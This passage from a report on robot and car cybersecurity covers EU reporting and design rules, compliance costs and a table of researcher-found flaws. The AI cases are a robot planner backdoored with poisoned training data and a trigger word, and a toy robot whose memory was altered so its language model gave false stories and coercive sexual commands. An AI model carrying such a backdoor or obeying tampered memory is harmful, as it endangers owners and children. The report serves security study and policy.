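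The duty to report exploited flaws already applies, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced on 11 September. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited flaw and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month. The duty also covers products that the company sold before the rest of the Act takes effect.

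The duty to report an attack within a day would not have applied to most of the robot flaws described so far, because researchers found them and there was no evidence of malicious use. For now, makers may still keep quiet about a serious flaw that only a researcher has demonstrated.

Until the rest of the Act applies, robots with radios that can reach the internet fall under cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, in force since August 2025. These requirements concern network damage, personal data and fraud, but do not directly address injuries caused by robots.

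### Standards for robots and American rules on origin

ISO 10218:2025 has two parts, one for industrial robots and one for the workplaces built around them. It added cybersecurity requirements, but only to the extent that security affects safety. It is written for trained workers and planned installations, so it is of limited use for a robot dog in a home. ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for robots that must balance, is also for industry. A company that sells walking robots today can design to European law, but no finished international standard covers how a two-legged robot should stop safely.

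American measures have focused more on where products come from. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department adopted a rule against certain connected-car hardware and software with links to China or Russia. The software ban starts in model year 2027. In September 2025 the department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs or other import restrictions. Such restrictions may keep out manufacturers the government distrusts, but they do not make a domestic robot's Bluetooth link more secure.

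### Whether the law protects the model after sale

European law protects an AI model after sale only in general terms. The Machinery Regulation covers "software and data" on which safety depends, which should include a model's weights if the maker relies on the model to prevent accidents. If the maker relies on a separate safety controller instead, it can argue that the model is not critical to safety. A better controller strengthens that argument, even though an altered model could still cause harm through slow, gentle movements.

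The Cyber Resilience Act closes much of this gap from December 2027. It requires products to protect stored data, commands, programs and configuration from changes the user has not authorised, and to report corruption. A model's weights are stored data, so the duty should cover them, but the Act does not mention weights or require a robot to prove to its owner which model it is running. For cars, UN Regulation 155 also treats unauthorised software changes as a risk to manage, but it has no specific test for the neural networks that drive the car.

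The EU's AI Act is more specific about attacks on models, including poisoned training data and manipulated pre-trained components. But EUROGIP explains that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write these requirements. They will apply to AI that performs a safety function, such as detecting people, so a planner that only decides which cup to fetch may fall outside them.

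Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that owns a robot can also become legally responsible as its manufacturer. This can happen if the company changes the software in a way the original maker did not foresee and the change creates a hazard that needs new protective measures. Retraining a VLA for a new task could count as such a change. The rule gives companies a business reason to test the retrained model, but it will not deter an intruder.

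### Costs and open research platforms

CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a position paper by the European machine-tool association and other industry groups, estimates that compliance costs more than €1 million per platform architecture, the common design behind a range of machines. The listed items add up to €1.33 million, including €1.2 million for six full-time staff over two years. That would be €133 per robot if spread over 10,000 robots but €13,300 per robot if spread over 100, which could keep a small maker out of the market.

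The figure comes from companies that want a delay, and it covers the work of complying, not the price of one defence. The groups' better argument is that the two European laws start less than eleven months apart, so a maker may have to assess the same robot twice. The groups also did not expect the supporting standards until late 2026. They estimate that duplicate work could cost certain makers €5 million, but they call 70% of these costs "generic and unavoidable", so it is unclear how much a later date would save. According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives sought a delay of at least 24 months for the Regulation's AI provisions.

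Locked software is a more basic problem for research robots, which the paper does not discuss. Laboratories buy the G1's developer version because they can run their own programs on it. A robot that accepts only software signed by Unitree would be useless for much of that work, and researchers would find it harder to look for flaws. The Machinery Regulation exempts machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories, but a humanoid on general sale probably does not qualify just because a university buys it.

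Makers can allow experiments without removing signature checks from every robot. A physical switch inside the casing could let the owner load unsigned software on the AI computer, while the motion computer and safety controller still accept only signed software. Attestation could show a later buyer that the switch is on. This design is compatible with the Cyber Resilience Act, which concerns changes the user has not authorised. It would not suit a laboratory that studies balance, because its researchers also need to replace the motion software. They would then have to provide their own barriers and emergency stop.

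## What the cases share, and how common such flaws are

Researchers who break into robots and cars usually gain more access than they go on to use, as in most of the main cases below. The last two cases, which involve Shark's robot vacuums and Energize Lab's talking toy robot Eiliko, began in the cloud.

| Machine | Way in | Access needed | What an attacker could reach | What researchers demonstrated | Fix |
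|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, B2, G1, H1 (UniPwn, 2025) | Bluetooth set-up | Bluetooth range | Root access to the motion computer | Restarting a robot | Missing from updates checked in October 2025 |
| Unitree G1 EDU (2026) | Bluetooth set-up and cloud | Bluetooth range and a free account | Root access to the motion computer | Root access; spread between two robots | Cloud fixed in July 2026; firmware fix unverified |
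| Unitree G1 EDU (2026) | Chat service | Ethernet cable or the robot's hotspot | Root access to the motion computer | Root access | No separately confirmed fix |
| Unitree Go2 (2025) | USB port | A cable | Permanent storage | Reading the storage | None reported |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 (2026) | Administration page and control app | The robot's internal Wi-Fi | Cameras, steering, emergency stop | Flaws described in an advisory | None reported by 4 December 2026 |
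| Volkswagen, Skoda and Mercedes head units (PerfektBlue, 2025) | Bluetooth | Bluetooth range and a confirmed pairing | A limited account on the head unit | Running their own code | Supplier patch in 2024; Volkswagen's repair still under way in December 2026 |
| Tesla phone key and key card (2022) | Bluetooth or NFC relay | One device near the car, one near the key | Doors and driving | Operating a car with its phone key 25 metres away | Optional PIN; no confirmed distance check |
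| Tesla entertainment system (2026) | USB port | Minutes inside the car | Root-level access to that system | The attack, on a workbench | No advisory by early December 2026 |
| Tesla Autopilot computer (2023) | Circuit board | The bare board and laboratory equipment | Root access, code, user data, keys | Extraction in a laboratory | No added protection found on the newer board |
| Autel car charger (2026) | NFC reader | A card held to the charger | The charger's computer | Running code at a contest | Firmware V1.40.81 |
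| Robot arm with a poisoned planner (MuTRAP, 2025) | Training data | Control of the training and a trigger word in a request | The robot's plans | Cutting a toy hand | A proposed judge, not tested on this attack |
| Shark vacuums (2026) | Cloud | One vacuum to take apart, then the internet | Root commands, camera, home map, Wi-Fi password | Control of a second vacuum | Cloud fixed on 20 July 2026 |
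| Energize Lab Eiliko (2026) | Cloud | The internet | Conversations and the robot's memory | Altering one reporter's robot | Company did not answer questions |

Researchers deliberately moved a machine in only three of these cases: the Tesla relay, the poisoned planner and the Shark vacuum. Darknavy also staged a takeover in which a Unitree humanoid rushed at a reporter. In the other cases, the warning that someone could get hurt is inferred from what the access would allow. That inference is strong for the G1, because its motion computer controls its legs. It is much weaker for Tesla's entertainment system, because Synacktiv did not show that an attacker could reach the brakes from there.

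### Trusting whoever is nearby

Both Bluetooth takeovers of Unitree's robots began with a robot that answered any device within range. The Go2's rules for claiming a robot and the 130-second window in which a Tesla accepted new keys relied on a similar assumption, that whoever is near the machine at the right moment is its owner. Makers find this assumption convenient because a new robot has no owner on record yet, but it is safe only while nobody else is close.

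Robots from makers other than Unitree have similar weaknesses. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published a study of a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. An IOActive article (2026) on the same machines describes sending motor commands over Bluetooth without a login from up to 70 metres away. It also reports the same kinds of flaw that IOActive found in robots in 2017. The article's author contributed to the March study, so the two accounts are not independent.

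### Secrets shared across a product line

Giving every robot the same key saves work at the factory, but an attacker who extracts the key from one robot can use it on the whole fleet. If extracting a key takes 100 hours and the fleet has 10,000 robots, the attacker's effort averages 36 seconds per robot, compared with 100 hours if each robot had its own key.

UniPwn is the clearest robot case, and the KARR car alarm had the same weakness. In both cases, someone could study one unit at home and then attack a stranger's machine by radio.

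### How one Shark vacuum gave access to others

Someone who took apart one Shark vacuum could control others, even though the vacuums did not share a secret. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 bought two vacuums and extracted the digital certificate that one of them used to identify itself to Amazon's cloud. According to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), tokay0 then used the certificate to run commands on the second vacuum, a different model, and control its movement. The vacuums stored maps of the home and an unencrypted Wi-Fi password, and those with a camera could also send live video.

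In IoT M2M Council's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State calls this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. The certificate identified one vacuum, but SharkNinja's cloud rules let anyone holding the certificate command other customers' vacuums. An older firmware version on another Shark vacuum had stricter permissions, so the company may have introduced the mistake later.

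An attacker needed physical access only once, to a vacuum they had bought. They could then reach other vacuums over the internet if they knew or guessed the serial numbers, so owners were exposed even if no stranger had ever touched their vacuum.

It is less certain how many vacuums an attacker could have controlled. In 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region of Amazon's cloud, and about 674,000 of those vacuums sent a reply associated with the command feature. CyberInsider says these 674,000 "appeared vulnerable". Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) explains that tokay0 observed their traffic but did not test them individually. The demonstration covered one other vacuum.

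SharkNinja received the report in March 2026 and had not fixed the flaw when tokay0 published it on 13 July. It fixed the flaw in its cloud a week later, so owners had nothing to install. On 21 July it said it had "completely addressed" the flaw, according to *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026). The timing suggests that publicity sped up the repair, though SharkNinja may already have been working on it.

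Unitree's cloud had the same kind of flaw, since it gave any account holder the key to any G1 EDU. IAPP's *Thought for the week* describes another example, in vacuums from the Chinese company DJI. An owner who wanted to steer his vacuum with a game controller found that the vacuum's access token also worked for about 7,000 others in more than 20 countries. DJI has since fixed the flaw. In all three cases the fault was in the maker's servers, where owners could not see or repair it.

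### A toy that anyone could reach from afar

The Eiliko case involved no short-range link. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, in which the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal got into Energize Lab's online service. He could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's whole active fleet of 68,000 robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

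A Verge reporter bought an Eiliko and spoke with it for ten minutes. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes, including the part where the toy said the reporter's secrets were safe. He then altered the robot's memory and changed how its language model answered. The robot called the reporter by the wrong name, told a false story of a car crash that had killed both parents, and argued that the Earth is flat.

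After the break-in, the robot still warned against getting into a stranger's car when the reporter asked about it. In a later test, though, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands. The model's training therefore prevented some harm, but not enough to make the toy safe for a child.

Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to all 68,000 robots at once, although the published test altered only one. An attacker using a Bluetooth flaw would have to get within range of each home or rely on infected robots to spread the attack. A cloud account flaw in a toy with no dangerous limbs can therefore put more people at risk than a Bluetooth flaw in a humanoid.

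### Differences between cars and robots

The cars had more barriers than Unitree's robots did between the radio and the parts that move the machine, but the steering attack on a Nissan Leaf shows that such barriers can fail.

Robot makers can often fix flaws faster than carmakers. A company that writes its own firmware and runs its own cloud can protect every customer within days, as SharkNinja eventually did. A Bluetooth patch for a car may have to pass through several companies before it reaches the car, as the patch for PerfektBlue did.

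Researchers have also studied cars more thoroughly than robot dogs. Sabouri drew on 130 publications for a survey of robot-dog security, but classed only 15 as peer-reviewed work validated on four-legged robots. Most of the rest came from related fields such as cars and drones, or from manufacturers' documents and flaw reports. Some risks to walking robots are therefore still inferred from research on machines that do not have to balance.

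### Differences between makers

Boston Dynamics gives each Spot its own key, while several Unitree models shared one. However, Sabouri compared makers using public documents and disclosed flaws, so an undisclosed weakness in Spot would not have affected the comparison.

The makers' responses to researchers differ at least as much as their designs. Unitree stopped answering the discoverers of UniPwn in 2025 but verified Laflamme's findings quickly in 2026. Ghost Robotics had no reported fix after either of the two advisories on its Vision 60. Yarbo (2026), which makes garden robots, published an advisory about its remote-diagnostics system on 8 May and later listed the repairs it had made. It also credited Andreas Makris, one of UniPwn's discoverers, with further findings. Yarbo's updates install automatically once a robot is online. These details about Yarbo come from the company's own account.

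### The Robotic Hacking Community's database

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the group's first analysis, which covers data up to 16 November.

| What the group counted | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records: attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
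| All records: attacker must touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robots: attack over a network, with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots: possible serious effect on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The security company VicOne helped build the database. According to the group's profile on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking teams and contests, researchers from VicOne's laboratory organise the group. VicOne's *As robots move into critical missions* calls the group "vendor-neutral" and also advertises the company's monitoring software for robots. VicOne has a commercial interest in showing that robots need protection, but the database is open, so outsiders can check the records.

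Alias Robotics, another security company, started a similar collection earlier. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* describes it as a community-contributed list of robot vulnerabilities and weaknesses, and it has more than 280 entries. That is more than the number of robot-specific records in the newer collection, so the total must depend partly on what each group chooses to include.

### What the figures can show about Bluetooth and ports

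The headline figure of 79.1% mostly describes drones and AI software, which account for 879 of the 1,134 records. Only 255 are specific to robots. Server software is usually reachable over a network and has no Bluetooth radio, so including it raises the combined figure.

The figure also combines attacks over a network with attacks from nearby, so we can't tell from it how many use Bluetooth. The robot records give a rough upper limit. If 167 of the 255 concern attacks over a network, at most 88, or about 35%, can concern attacks that work only from nearby. Those 88 also include any flaws that require a login, a user's action or physical contact, so the true number is probably lower.

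Even that limit depends on how scorers classify each flaw. CISA scored the main PerfektBlue flaw as if it could be exploited from anywhere on a network, although the attack uses Bluetooth. Errors like this make short-range attacks look rarer than they are. Similarly, a count of flaws that need no login would miss the UniPwn entry whose scorer wrongly assumed the attacker already had privileges on the robot.

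Physical flaws may be under-reported. A service port is meant to give technicians access, so a researcher who gets in through one may not consider it a flaw, and the maker may reply that the port works as intended. Classification can also hide a physical step. In the Shark case, tokay0 opened a vacuum to get the certificate but then attacked over the internet. The eight records therefore do not show that ports are safe.

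### Why the number of flaws is not the number of robots at risk

Counting every record in the public catalogue equally doesn't show how many people live or work near a vulnerable machine. UniPwn, a single attack, has four entries. The Shark flaw had none when tokay0 published it, although it may have affected hundreds of thousands of vacuums.

Researchers also favour robots that are cheap and easy to buy, such as Unitree's. A hospital robot sold only under contract may have no recorded flaws because no outsider has been able to test it.

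AI is also increasing the number of published flaws. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly additions to the CVE catalogue doubled in 2026. In the March study of consumer robots, an AI agent had access to each robot and its product name, but not to documentation or earlier research. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such tools let people without specialist knowledge find flaws in robots. Alias Robotics built the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. If the tools do make searching easier, the number of known robot flaws will rise even if new robots are no less secure.

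### Fixes and physical effects

The group confirmed a fix for about half the robot records, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 robot flaws may also have been fixed. A maker may repair its cloud service without issuing a new firmware version, or release firmware that nobody outside has tested, as Unitree did for the G1 EDU. Much AI software has a public record of every change, which makes its fixes easier to confirm. Even when a fix is confirmed, owners may not have it yet. PerfektBlue's patch, for example, took more than two years to reach some cars.

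Despite these uncertainties, the gap of 40 percentage points is hard to dismiss as just poor documentation, because a buyer who cannot tell whether the maker has fixed a robot's flaws has to treat the robot as vulnerable.

The group stresses that its figure for physical safety is its own assessment, not a count of proven attacks. Research on drones has a similar gap. Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues found in *CPExploiter* that 76.3% of studies of cyberattacks on drones stopped after finding and confirming a flaw, without testing whether an attack could have a meaningful physical effect. Some of the 81 robot flaws might therefore be harmless in practice, for example because a separate controller limits the robot's speed. Flaws outside the 81 might become dangerous in combination, as the smaller PerfektBlue flaws did when they helped attackers use the main one.

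### Evidence of real attacks

No published account of these cases confirms that a criminal has used a short-range attack on a robot. AHA! classed the known use of UniPwn as proof of concept, and INCIBE recorded no exploitation of the Vision 60 flaws. Vacuum Wars reported no public evidence of attacks on Shark's customers, and TechSpot attributes the Eiliko intrusion to a researcher. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a report from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, urges organisations to take the risks "extremely seriously", but the Bluetooth hijackings and robot-to-robot infections it mentions are demonstrations by researchers.

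Few criminals may have had a reason to try such attacks. A thief or vandal has to find a vulnerable robot and stand near it, while the internet offers many more targets at less risk of arrest. Modern Robotics & A.I. considers the practical risk to most British households small at present. Police forces, armed forces and laboratories with many identical robots have more reason for concern, because attackers may seek out their machines.

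The lack of confirmed attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened for robots than for office computers. An intruder with root access can delete the traces, and many owners would assume strange behaviour was a malfunction. When a robot dog ran into children at a conference in Beijing in August 2025, the published account gave no cause. Investigators can rule out an attack in such a case only if the robot keeps records that an intruder cannot alter.
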